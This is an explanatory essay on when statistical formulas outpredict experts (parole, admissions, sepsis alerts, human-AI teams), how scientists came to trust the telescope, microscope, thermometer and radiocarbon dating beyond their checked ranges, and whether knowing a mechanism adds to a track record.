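In the earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, could find, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. For each offender he took 21 facts, such as the type of crime, the length of the sentence and the person's age, and simply counted how many of them favoured success. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Pollock, in *Notes on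 Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the figures that Meehl gave for two of them, which imply these error rates:

| | Burgess's count | One psychiatrist | Another psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when predicting success | 24% | 15% | 20% |
| Wrong when predicting failure | 31% | 70% | 49% |

The psychiatrists made fewer errors than the count when they predicted success, but they could leave out cases they considered doubtful, while the count gave a prediction for everyone. When they predicted failure, one of the psychiatrists was wrong more than twice as often as the count.

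Dawes and colleagues describe a later study of prisoners considered for parole in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer met each prisoner, read the reports on him, rated his prospects and made a recommendation, which the parole board followed in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to who failed, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, although the interviewers had the same facts.

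Neither result is impressive, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes. The comparison is also a little unfair to the interviewers, because researchers could follow only the prisoners whom the board released and could not check the interviewers' judgments about the 15 percent who stayed in prison.

### What the pooled studies found

By 1954, Meehl had found 16 to 20 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinicians or better, and Grove and Meehl think even the exception should have counted as a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies in 2000, covering diagnoses, school grades, business failures and criminal behaviour, among other things. Formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate.

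Of the studies behind this average, Grove and Meehl counted 64 as wins for the formula, 8 as wins for the clinicians, and 64 as ties. They counted a win only if the difference had some practical importance, such as 60 percent of predictions right against 50 percent. The eight wins for clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did.

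Later reviews also found that formulas predict better. Among 67 studies of mental health practitioners, formulas were 13 percent more accurate than practitioners in the most rigorous comparisons. A 2013 analysis of pooled hiring studies found that formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the predictions of people who judged the same information as a whole.

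Clinicians and formulas tied in almost half the studies, although clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Someone who trusts clinicians may say that relying on them lost nothing where they tied. But where clinicians had more information and still tied, that information and their understanding of it only made up for their being worse at combining the facts.

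Some of the exceptions come from medicine. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which intensive-care doctors predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctors had examined the patients and may have noticed things that the system did not include. A revised system, APACHE-III, later did better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

### Why crude weights do nearly as well

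A formula's success hardly depends on the exact weight it gives each fact, as Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979). In one of his examples, the task was to predict how lecturers at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students in psychology. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at 0.19 with these ratings. A formula with weights fitted to other students in the group reached 0.38, and one that put three measures on the same scale and added them with equal weights reached 0.48.

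The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose two measures, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate with each other at 0.5. Suppose also that the best possible formula is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. The correlation between this and the crude sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is

(2 + 1)(1 + 0.5) / √[(4 + 1 + 2) × (1 + 1 + 1)] = 4.5 / √21 ≈ 0.98

The two formulas therefore rank people almost identically. If the best one correlates at 0.50 with the outcome, the crude one correlates at 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. This works only if each measure is scored in the right direction. Weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns that will not recur. Equal weights avoid this problem, which is how the crude formula could predict better at Oregon.

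Clinicians do worse than a crude sum partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to try to tell psychosis from neurosis, and built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. Each formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time. Grove and Meehl report that researchers had repeated this result in 15 studies by 1981.

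Researchers can split an expert's judgement into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, and a systematic remainder. The expert's understanding of how the facts fit together should show up in the remainder. Dawes and colleagues report that, in study after study, the remainder had no relation to accuracy.

Experts still contributed a good deal. Expert opinion decided which of Burgess's 21 facts counted for an offender and which against, and the pathologists had to know what to look for on a slide. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases over to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate, but that finding the formula takes some expertise.

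### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example against relying on a formula. A sociologist's formula for predicting who will go to the cinema gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still use the 0.84 estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and its data may include too few people with hip casts to estimate a rate for them.

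Such cases matter because, as Grove and Meehl point out, each unusual fact may be rare while the people to whom at least one applies make up a sizeable group. Someone who knows why people can or cannot get to a cinema can deal with all these cases, including kinds that have never come up before.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it justifies most overrides. Anyone can verify that a person is in a hip cast, and everyone knows how it limits movement. But a parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seems to have matured relies on a doubtful fact and a doubtful connection between that fact and crime.

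They add an arithmetical argument about predictions with only two possible answers. When the clinician and the formula agree, both are right or both are wrong. When they disagree, exactly one is right. If clinicians were right in most disagreements, they would beat the formula overall. They do not, so they must be wrong in at least half of them.

This leaves room for some good overrides, as Grove and Meehl recognise. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula in 200 cases out of 1,000. In 40 of them she has spotted something like a broken leg, and she is right in 30. In the other 160 she has merely weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and she is right in 60. Overall, she is right in 90 of the 200 cases and the formula in 110. But somebody who followed the formula except in the 40 special cases would be right in 130. Grove and Meehl wanted clinicians to set a high threshold for overriding,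 and in 1996 they knew of no study that had measured how often such special overrides were right.

Dawes ran a similar test on his own colleagues. The psychology department at Oregon had decided to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a certain level. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above that level, but he secretly passed on any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength. The committee did not notice, and it rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. Someone above the cutoff always had an equal strength. These strengths were unlike the broken leg because they did not outweigh everything else in the file.

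### Letting people override

Organisations often give people a formula's answer and let them change it. In an early test of this by the psychologist Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. When the counsellors could see the formula's predictions, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Seeing the formula's predictions did help the weaker counsellors, who then did as well as the good ones.

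People who know more about a subject can gain less from a rule. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the league had won 70 percent of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it.

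*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it did not have and to react less strongly to striking events.

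In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's reading of chest X-rays, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's reading did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same image.

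*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better still, but when the AI alone was better, people tended to make its results worse. People who do worse than the system overall also seem to be poor at recognising its mistakes. Better systems have since replaced most of the AI systems in these experiments, so the average loss may have changed.

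### When theory should beat a formula

Some clinicians accept that they are poor calculators but say they can work out a small theory of the individual patient and deduce what he will do. Grove and Meehl reply that people can predict accurately this way only if they have a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to the quantities in its equations, and instruments that measure those quantities accurately. They say that astronomy and chemistry come close to meeting these conditions, but that no social science meets any of them.

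Understanding a case can produce accurate predictions under the right conditions, as an example from astronomy shows. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place. A table of past discoveries could not have given the position. Le Verrier could calculate it because he had Newton's laws and decades of measurements of Uranus, and because hardly anything else in the solar system affected the result.

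The old friends a prisoner meets in his first days of freedom may determine whether he offends again, but a parole board cannot know which ones he will meet. A causal theory would need to include this, but a formula fitted to past cases does not, because the people in its data met old friends too, and the effects are already part of its error rate. This advantage lasts only while such influences remain about as common and as strong as they were in the data. Weather forecasting, where systems trained on past weather now compete with physical theory, falls somewhere between astronomy and parole.

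### A sepsis formula in new hospitals

Clinicians often object that a formula from another clinic may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl answer that if a formula has beaten clinicians by 20 percent in several places, it would still be ahead after losing 10 percent at a new clinic. They would use it unless there were a positive reason to think the new patients very different. This is simple induction, though the clinic can also sensibly compare its patients' ages and diagnoses with those of the original group. They add that clinicians trained elsewhere bring habits of judgement that may not suit the new patients either.

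Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a formula that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had fitted the formula to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. A common measure of such a formula is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect formula 1. Epic reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83.

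Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's formula on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and at the alert level the hospital used, the formula missed two thirds of them. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the drop from Epic's reported result may come from the definition rather than the change of hospital.

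Later work suggests that the formula relied partly on the doctors. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that warnings issued before doctors had begun to test or treat patients for sepsis were no better than chance. They suspect that some of the data in the formula reflected doctors' own suspicions. A formula like this can have a good record where doctors act early, yet give them little new information. Another study, of nine hospitals in one network, found that the formula did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses.

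Some evidence is more favourable. In a randomised trial in an emergency department (Tarabichi et al., 2022), staff who saw the formula's warnings gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, versus 3.0 hours in the comparison group. Epic has since revised the formula and recommended that hospitals fit it to their own patients before using it.

Wong and colleagues did not score doctors' predictions in the same way, so their result does not show that doctors would have predicted sepsis better. It is a reason not to assume that a formula will stay as accurate when it is used in a new setting. Grove and Meehl had recommended that a clinic keep a tally of hits and misses over a few hundred cases, which takes little effort. Epic's customers had the data to do this from the start.

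### From familiar cases to new ones

These comparisons almost always tested formulas on new people from the same population as the old cases, which is where a record is most informative. They therefore provide little evidence about how experts and formulas would compare after a change that makes the old cases a poor guide.

Few of the experts were reasoning explicitly from a mechanism. Grove and Meehl assume that a clinician usually estimates in her head what a formula would calculate. The studies are strong evidence against relying on this kind of judgment in familiar cases, however confident or experienced the expert is. They are weaker evidence about a pharmacologist who measures how fast an old patient's liver clears a drug and uses that to calculate the level in the blood.

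The pharmacologist meets some of Grove and Meehl's conditions for using a theory, because she can measure how quickly a patient clears a drug and accurately calculate its level in the blood. With benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that killed elderly patients, this would have been enough to make her doubt the trials' safety record, but not to predict the deaths.

It takes less knowledge to doubt a formula's record than to make a prediction to replace it. A nurse who learned that the sepsis formula used signs that doctors already suspected sepsis would have reason to distrust it for patients whose doctors did not, even if she knew nothing about how sepsis develops. But people can find such reasons too easily, as most of the judges did. Grove and Meehl still leave some room for them. If a parole law changes and there are good theoretical grounds to expect the change to affect a formula's accuracy,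 they want researchers to test the formula again. Recognizing which changes in the law would matter takes some understanding of why people break parole.

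## Why do we trust measuring instruments outside the range where they were checked?

A hospital can retest its sepsis formula on a few hundred cases, because staff soon learn which patients had sepsis. Someone who measures the temperature of a furnace or the age of a bone often has no other way to find the true value. People may trust an instrument in such cases for three reasons: they understand how it works, they have *calibrated* it (compared its readings with known values), or they have found that instruments built on different principles give the same answer.

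Calibration gives an instrument a track record, and a theory of the instrument explains how it works. Agreement between different instruments is a separate kind of evidence, since it can support trusting all of them before anyone fully understands any of them.

### Galileo turns his telescope on the sky

By January 1610 Galileo had a telescope that magnified about twenty times. People could easily check what it showed on Earth. In Rome in 1611, his guests counted the windows of a palace sixteen Italian miles away, and anyone who doubted the count could ride there. But nobody could go to Jupiter to check whether the four points of light Galileo had seen beside it were moons, as he believed.

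The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Against Method* (1975), argues that the telescope's success on Earth gave Galileo no good reason to trust it when he looked at the sky. Scholars then commonly believed that heavenly bodies were made of different matter and obeyed different laws. People looking at a distant house through a telescope could also ignore blur and coloured fringes because they knew what houses look like, but nobody had seen a planet up close.

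No one had an adequate theory either. Galileo claimed to have built the telescope through a deep study of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another. Yet half a year after publishing his discoveries, he was still trying to get a copy of Johannes Kepler's 1604 book on optics. Kepler's theory implied that an object near the focus of a magnifying glass should appear enormously far away, and anyone with a magnifying glass can see that it does not.

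Early telescope observations of the sky were poor. In April 1610 Galileo let twenty-four professors in Bologna try the telescope. Kepler's pupil Horky reported that "below it works wonderfully; in the heavens it deceives one", because some stars appeared double. According to their host, nobody saw Jupiter's newly discovered moons distinctly. Galileo also drew a round feature on the Moon so large that it should be visible to the naked eye, but it is not. Feyerabend thinks Galileo trusted the telescope because it showed Mars varying in brightness as the Copernican theory required, whereas Mars hardly varied to the naked eye. If so, Galileo was using a doubtful theory and a doubtful instrument to support each other.

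Some of these faults do not count heavily against the telescope. A drawing can be wrong because of the person who drew it, and Feyerabend himself grants that poor focusing can double an image. In *Galileo’s knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope*, Zik and Hon (2013) argue that Galileo knew far more about lenses than he disclosed. He knew that users had to lengthen or shorten the tube to focus it, and that covering part of the front lens made objects more distinct. He told readers to measure the magnification by fixing two circles to a wall, one twenty times as wide as the other, then looking at the small circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large one with the other eye. If the circles seemed equal, the telescope magnified twenty times.

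This was careful calibration, but Galileo could have learned all of it by trial and error. So it does not show that he had a theory he could use to tell whether the telescope would work on the sky.

Philip Kitcher answers such doubts without relying on Galileo's knowledge of optics. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) sets out his reply and tries to repair it. Once people had checked the telescope in Venice, nobody asked for a new check in London. Galileo had to make the difference between Earth and sky seem as unimportant as the difference between those two cities. He could show, for things both on Earth and in the sky, that everyone saw through the telescope what only sharp-eyed people could see without it. He also pointed to changes in the sky, which undermined the belief that the heavens were of a different, unchanging kind.

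Magnus objects that simple induction is weak because it is not enough to have no reason to expect the instrument to behave differently outside the range where it was checked. He wants a positive reason to expect it to keep working. His reason is that the telescope is the same object, used in the same way, whether it points at a tower or a planet.

Modern optics gives a better reason to trust Galileo's telescope on the sky. To focus on an object at a large distance *d*, the observer has to set the lenses about *f*²/*d* farther apart than for a star, where *f* is the focal length of the front lens. In one of Galileo's surviving telescopes, *f* is 0.98 metres. Refocusing it from a wall 25 metres away to a star moves the lenses by about 4 centimetres, but refocusing from a palace 3 kilometres away moves them by only a third of a millimetre. Light from the palace enters the telescope in almost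 the same way as light from Jupiter, so the test on the palace covered most of what could go wrong inside the tube, though not the eye's response to a bright point on a dark background.

Other observers helped settle whether the moons Galileo saw around Jupiter were real. Kitcher credits Galileo with distributing telescopes that gave increasingly consistent results, although *Replication or Monopoly* argues that he did little to help others repeat his discoveries. By the end of 1610, Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen the moons with telescopes of their own. The points of light also changed position from night to night and stayed with Jupiter as it moved, whereas a flaw in a lens should have put spots beside any bright object.

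### Looking at a grid that we made

In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, with good reason, because the lenses of the time blurred everything and added false colours. In *Microscopes*, a chapter from 1983, the philosopher Ian Hacking asks why biologists now believe what they see through microscopes, and thinks that theory plays only a small part. People were right about much of what they saw before 1873, when Ernst Abbe explained how a microscope forms an image. Physicists also kept trusting the field emission microscope's pictures of molecules after they changed their minds about how it produced them. They had first taken the pictures for shadows, then decided that they came from diffraction, the spreading of waves around obstacles.

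Hacking's first argument concerns the tiny metal grids on which biologists mount specimens. A technician draws a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. Through a microscope, we see the same squares and letters. We know what the grid should look like because we made it, so we can use it to check the microscope on something too small to inspect by eye.

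Hacking's argument has a gap, because he says we rely partly on microscopes to know that the shrinking process works. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thinks it reasonable to withhold belief about things nobody can see unaided, similarly argues that we can compare a tree's reflection in a pond with the tree, but nobody can compare the image of a single-celled animal with the animal. Magnus suggests making a series of grids, from one that everybody can read without help down to one that nobody can. If a microscope is right about all the grids we can check, including those at the limit of sight, we have some reason to trust it on the next one down. Biologists can then check an electron microscope against a light microscope in the range they share, and trust it a little beyond that.

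Hacking's second argument concerns dense bodies, small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. His teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope was creating them. Skaer photographed platelets on a lettered grid with an electron microscope, then treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed the same squares with a light microscope. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer realized he had been wrong. An electron microscope sends a beam of electrons through the specimen, which has almost nothing in common physically with fluorescence, so Hacking thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both processes produced the same false pattern.

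Suppose two microscopes photograph the same square of a platelet sample. The square has a hundred places where a dot could appear, and each photograph shows five. If both microscopes scattered false dots at random, the chance of a perfect match would be one in about 75 million, the number of ways to choose five places out of a hundred. This assumes that their errors are independent. If slicing or preserving the platelets made some material clump, both microscopes would correctly show clumps that were not there in the living cell. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such damage would matter far more than the chance of a random match.

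Agreement between two instruments rules out faults that belong to only one of them, but not faults in something they share. A biologist who worries about how the specimen was prepared has to vary the preparation as well. Besides matching pictures, Hacking mentions biochemical tests and the experience of injecting fluid into a chosen part of a cell while watching the needle go in.

### Which thermometer is right?

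The makers of the first thermometers had no temperature standard to calibrate them against. Suppose we mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks into equal parts. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, gives these figures.

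At most one of the three fluids expands evenly with temperature. To find out which, we would have to compare each fluid's expansion with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer we already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We use a law, X = *f*(Y), to infer a quantity we cannot observe, X, from one we can, Y, but we cannot test the law without knowing X. The difficulty resembles the extrapolator's circle.

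In 1772 the scientist De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a half-and-half mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and the chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption. In the 1820s Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a mathematical argument for air thermometers, but it relied on the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, which physicists later abandoned.

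The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory, and published his results in 1847. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, then all thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another, since a body has only one temperature at a time. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
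|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 °C | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 °C | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 °C | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers agreed at 100 degrees because their makers had set them to, but they differed by 6.5 degrees at the highest temperature tested. Regnault could therefore tell, without knowing the true temperature, that at least one was wrong. He then varied the density of the air in air thermometers. These stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026).

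Regnault used a mercury thermometer to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes in his apparatus. This did not undermine his test, because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly have changed the result, and he was testing only whether the final readings agreed.

Passing the test does not prove that a thermometer is right. All air thermometers could agree on the same wrong number if the pressure of air rose slightly faster at high temperatures than at low ones. A thermometer filled with another gas read 317.7 degrees when an air thermometer read 320.7. The test could not have settled which type to use if both had passed.

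Theory later supported Regnault's choice of instrument. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature scale from the laws of heat and work, without reference to any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes. Regnault could not have designed this test, because the theory behind it did not exist when he chose his instrument.

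### Below frozen mercury and above red heat

During a Siberian winter between 1733 and 1743, the explorer Johann Gmelin reported a temperature of −120 °F. He trusted his mercury thermometer more than his senses, but the mercury had frozen and shrunk, so the reading was too low. Magnus's reason for trusting an instrument would have misled Gmelin, because he was using the same thermometer in the same way as in milder weather.

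In 1781 Thomas Hutchins measured the freezing point of mercury by putting a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooling both until the outer mercury began to freeze while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid. The thermometer read −40 °F, which is also −40 °C. This method assumed that mercury contracts evenly until it freezes. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured temperatures in the same range with a *thermocouple*, which measures temperature by the electric current that flows when the junction of two metals is heated or cooled. He first showed that it agreed with an air thermometer down to the temperature of a very cold paste made with dry ice. He then used it to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this.

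Chang notes that when different kinds of thermometer are checked only against one another, each supports the others but none has an independent check. Their agreement is still good evidence, because thermometers based on the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and an electric current could all be wrong together only if their errors matched.

High temperatures were much harder to measure. The potter Josiah Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks as it gets hotter, and in 1782 he used this shrinkage to measure the heat of his kilns. His scale began at red heat, where mercury thermometers no longer worked. He connected the two scales with a piece of silver, comparing its expansion with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. From this he calculated that one of his degrees equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees.

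| Melting point | Wedgwood's conversion | Other methods of the period | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 °F | 1,000 to 2,233 °F | about 1,763 °F |
| Gold | 5,237 °F | 1,301 to 2,590 °F | about 1,948 °F |

Wedgwood's silver scale overlapped with the scale on either side of it, as the method requires. But he had no good reason to think that silver and clay changed size evenly across the whole range, and an error in the conversion grew with every degree above red heat. He took red heat as 1,077 °F and found that silver melted 28 of his degrees higher. To match the modern melting point, each of those degrees would have to equal about 25 °F.

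The rival methods measured how much ice a hot object melted, how long an object took to cool, or how much platinum expanded. According to the NYU notes, Chang judged each to be as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their results were often hundreds of degrees apart but much closer to one another than to his, and scientists sided with the group, correctly as it turned out.

Wedgwood's critics also assumed that clay and mercury measured the same thing. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it, so a new way of measuring would strictly need a new name. Chang answers that people can extend a concept before they have a way to measure it. A potter who knows that a hotter kiln melts what a cooler one leaves solid already has some idea of temperature above the range of mercury, and a new scale has to fit both that idea and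 the old readings.

### How old is a piece of wood?

Archaeologists who use radiocarbon dating rely on theory, calibration and agreement all at once. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, high in the atmosphere. Plants take it in from the air, and animals take it in from plants. After death no more comes in, and what is left decays, with half of it gone in about 5,730 years. If a sample began with an amount *N*₀ and now has *N*, its age is

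*t* = (5,730 / ln 2) × ln(*N*₀/*N*) ≈ 8,267 × ln(*N*₀/*N*)

A piece of wood with 32.6 percent of the starting amount would be 8,267 × ln(1/0.326), or about 9,260 years old.

Nobody can measure *N*₀, the initial amount of carbon-14, in a tree that died thousands of years ago. Willard Libby, who developed radiocarbon dating in the 1940s, assumed that the level of carbon-14 in the air had always been about the same. He and James Arnold tested the method on objects of known age, including wood from Egyptian tombs more than 4,000 years old, and the dates were right within the measurement error of the time. Libby had both a theory and a calibration, but the calibration was too coarse to reveal a fault in the theory.

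From the late 1950s, researchers measured carbon-14 more precisely in tree rings, whose ages they could count, and found that its level in the air had varied. That level depends on the strength of the Earth's magnetic field and the Sun's activity, which both affect how many cosmic rays arrive, and on how much carbon the oceans absorb. A plant that grew when the air held more carbon-14 began with more, so its remains now look younger than they are.

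Laboratories correct for this with a calibration curve. They first calculate a conventional age with Libby's old half-life of 5,568 years, which they keep so that results remain comparable, and then read the calendar age from the curve. Both ages count back from 1950. These are approximate figures from IntCal20, the 2020 curve for the Northern Hemisphere:

| Carbon-14 left | Conventional age | Calendar age | Correction |
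|---|---|---|---|
| 32.6% | 9,000 years | about 10,200 years | 1,200 years |
| 8.3% | 20,000 years | about 24,000 years | 4,000 years |

The outdated half-life accounts for only about 260 years of the first correction and 600 of the second. The rest arises because, by this reckoning, the air held more carbon-14 than the modern standard, about 12 percent more 10,200 years ago and about 50 percent more 24,000 years ago.

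Agreement between laboratories could not have exposed this error. Some laboratories count the decays in a sample, while others count the carbon-14 atoms with an accelerator. The machines are very different, but both methods require an assumed value for *N*₀, so the laboratories would have agreed on the same wrong date. Tree rings exposed the error because counting them does not involve carbon-14.

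Researchers also extended the tree-ring record by overlapping. The pattern of wide and narrow rings from the early life of a living tree matches the outer rings of an older, dead one, whose inner rings match a still older one. By repeating this, they have built a continuous sequence reaching back more than 12,000 years. The radiocarbon calibration curve goes back about 55,000 years, and its older part uses other natural records. One is a set of stalagmites from Hulu Cave in China, which researchers date by the decay of uranium to thorium. Another is the mud of Lake Suigetsu in Japan, which settles in yearly layers and contains leaves that took their carbon straight from the air.

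Stalagmites get some of their carbon from ancient limestone that has no carbon-14 left, so they look too old, by roughly 450 years at Hulu. Researchers can measure this offset where the stalagmites overlap with the tree rings. For earlier periods they have to assume it stayed about the same, although the climate was very different during the ice age. The leaves from Lake Suigetsu provide a check because limestone does not affect them. However, researchers can miss or miscount the layers of mud used to date the leaves. If the two records agree at 30,000 years, neither error is likely to be large there.

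### Where the steps break

People extended the range of the telescope, the microscope, the thermometer and the calibration curve in overlapping steps. At each step, they compared a new instrument or record with one they already trusted, in a range that both covered, and then relied on the new one beyond that range. The overlap gives the new instrument a track record, but it can't show that the relation between the two continues outside the range they share. For that, people need a theory or another instrument whose faults are different.

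Errors can also build up over many steps. If each of five steps introduces an error of 1 percent, the total will typically be about 2.2 percent when the errors are independent, and about 5 percent when they are all in the same direction. Scientists cannot tell which has happened by looking at one step at a time, so they value a method like uranium dating, which covers the whole range and is not affected by errors in the earlier steps.

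At the far end of a range, often only one method still works, and small disturbances can outweigh what it measures. After 50,000 years, a sample has only about 0.2 percent of its carbon-14 left. If modern carbon makes up 1 percent of the carbon in a piece of coal millions of years old, the decay formula gives an age of about 38,000 years (8,267 × ln 100), even though the formula is correct and the machine may be counting atoms perfectly.

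An instrument may still tell us something when its range does not overlap with another's. Before Wedgwood used silver to link his clay scale to Fahrenheit's, he could not say how hot a kiln was in Fahrenheit degrees. But clay that had shrunk more had been in a hotter fire, so he could still tell which of two firings was hotter.

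## Is mechanism knowledge only a track record of the parts?

An aircraft's mechanical altimeter contains a sealed metal capsule that swells as the air around it thins, and levers turn the swelling into the movement of a pointer. Someone who knows this has a reason to trust the altimeter over mountains where nobody has checked it. But her only reason to believe that the capsule will swell on the next flight may be that such capsules always have. We could say the same of the spring in a kitchen scale, an enzyme in the liver, or one of the tiny logic gates that combine signals in a computer.

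On this reductive view, understanding a mechanism replaces one track record with many smaller ones, one for each part, and so gives no second ground for trust. If a source's own record sets no bound on its errors in untested conditions, it is hard to see why the records of its parts would.

### Hume's problem and Glennan's answer

The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He held that when one thing causes another, we see only that the second follows the first, never a power in the first that makes the second happen. We must therefore learn from experience what follows what, and Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. An argument from experience would be circular, because it would already assume the resemblance. This is the *problem of induction*. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought causation was only regular succession,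 and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes a realist reading on which he did not.

Hume considered the reply that things have hidden powers. Bread has nourished us, so the loaves we ate must have had some power to nourish. It does not follow that the next loaf, which merely looks the same, has that power too. To show that it does, we would have to appeal to experience again.

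In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (1996), the philosopher Stuart Glennan argues that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. A falling barometer does not cause the storm that follows, because no mechanism runs from the barometer to the weather. Glennan is answering Hume's puzzle about what distinguishes a cause from something that merely happens first. Howick and colleagues credit him with arguing that a mechanism solves the problem of induction, which is a different puzzle of Hume's. Glennan also argues that mechanisms can explain every law except the fundamental laws of physics, and that this exception does not undermine his account.

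Glennan's account explains why some regularities are more than coincidences, but it does not show that they will continue. A mechanism works because its parts behave in certain ways, and explaining that behaviour requires a smaller mechanism with parts of its own. The chain ends at regularities that no mechanism explains, though in practice people stop much earlier. A mechanic who trusts a spring because of the steel it is made of relies on experience of how steel behaves. The chapter *Mechanisms* describes a similar objection, that generalisations about how the parts interact account for all the causation in a mechanism.

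### Do parts carry their powers with them?

Nancy Cartwright rejects Hume's picture. In her chapter *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, she argues that regularities are rare and that the basic facts are about *capacities*, the stable powers of things to bring about effects. A regularity appears only when parts with these capacities are suitably arranged and nothing disturbs them. She calls such an arrangement a *nomological machine*. The Sun and one planet form such a machine, in which the Sun's attraction keeps the planet on an ellipse as long as no other massive body comes near. If we add the other planets, the Sun attracts as before, but the path is no longer a perfect ellipse.

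If Cartwright is right, a test of one part shows more than what that part did in the test. Scientists find out what a cause does in isolation and then treat this as its contribution when other causes are also at work. Cartwright's report *Causal powers* (2007) calls this the analytic method and says that both physics and economics use it. A list of past motions would not justify this step, because a planet's motion changes when other bodies are present, even though the sun still attracts it in the same way.

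Cartwright's comparison of irritability with electric charge helps to show where the reductive view is right. She describes herself as irritable, and her family and colleagues can know this only from many past occasions, so their knowledge is a track record. But scientists can establish that a body is charged without waiting for it to attract or repel anything, and they have an exact formula for how strongly it will do so. They can therefore predict what a new body will do before it has any record.

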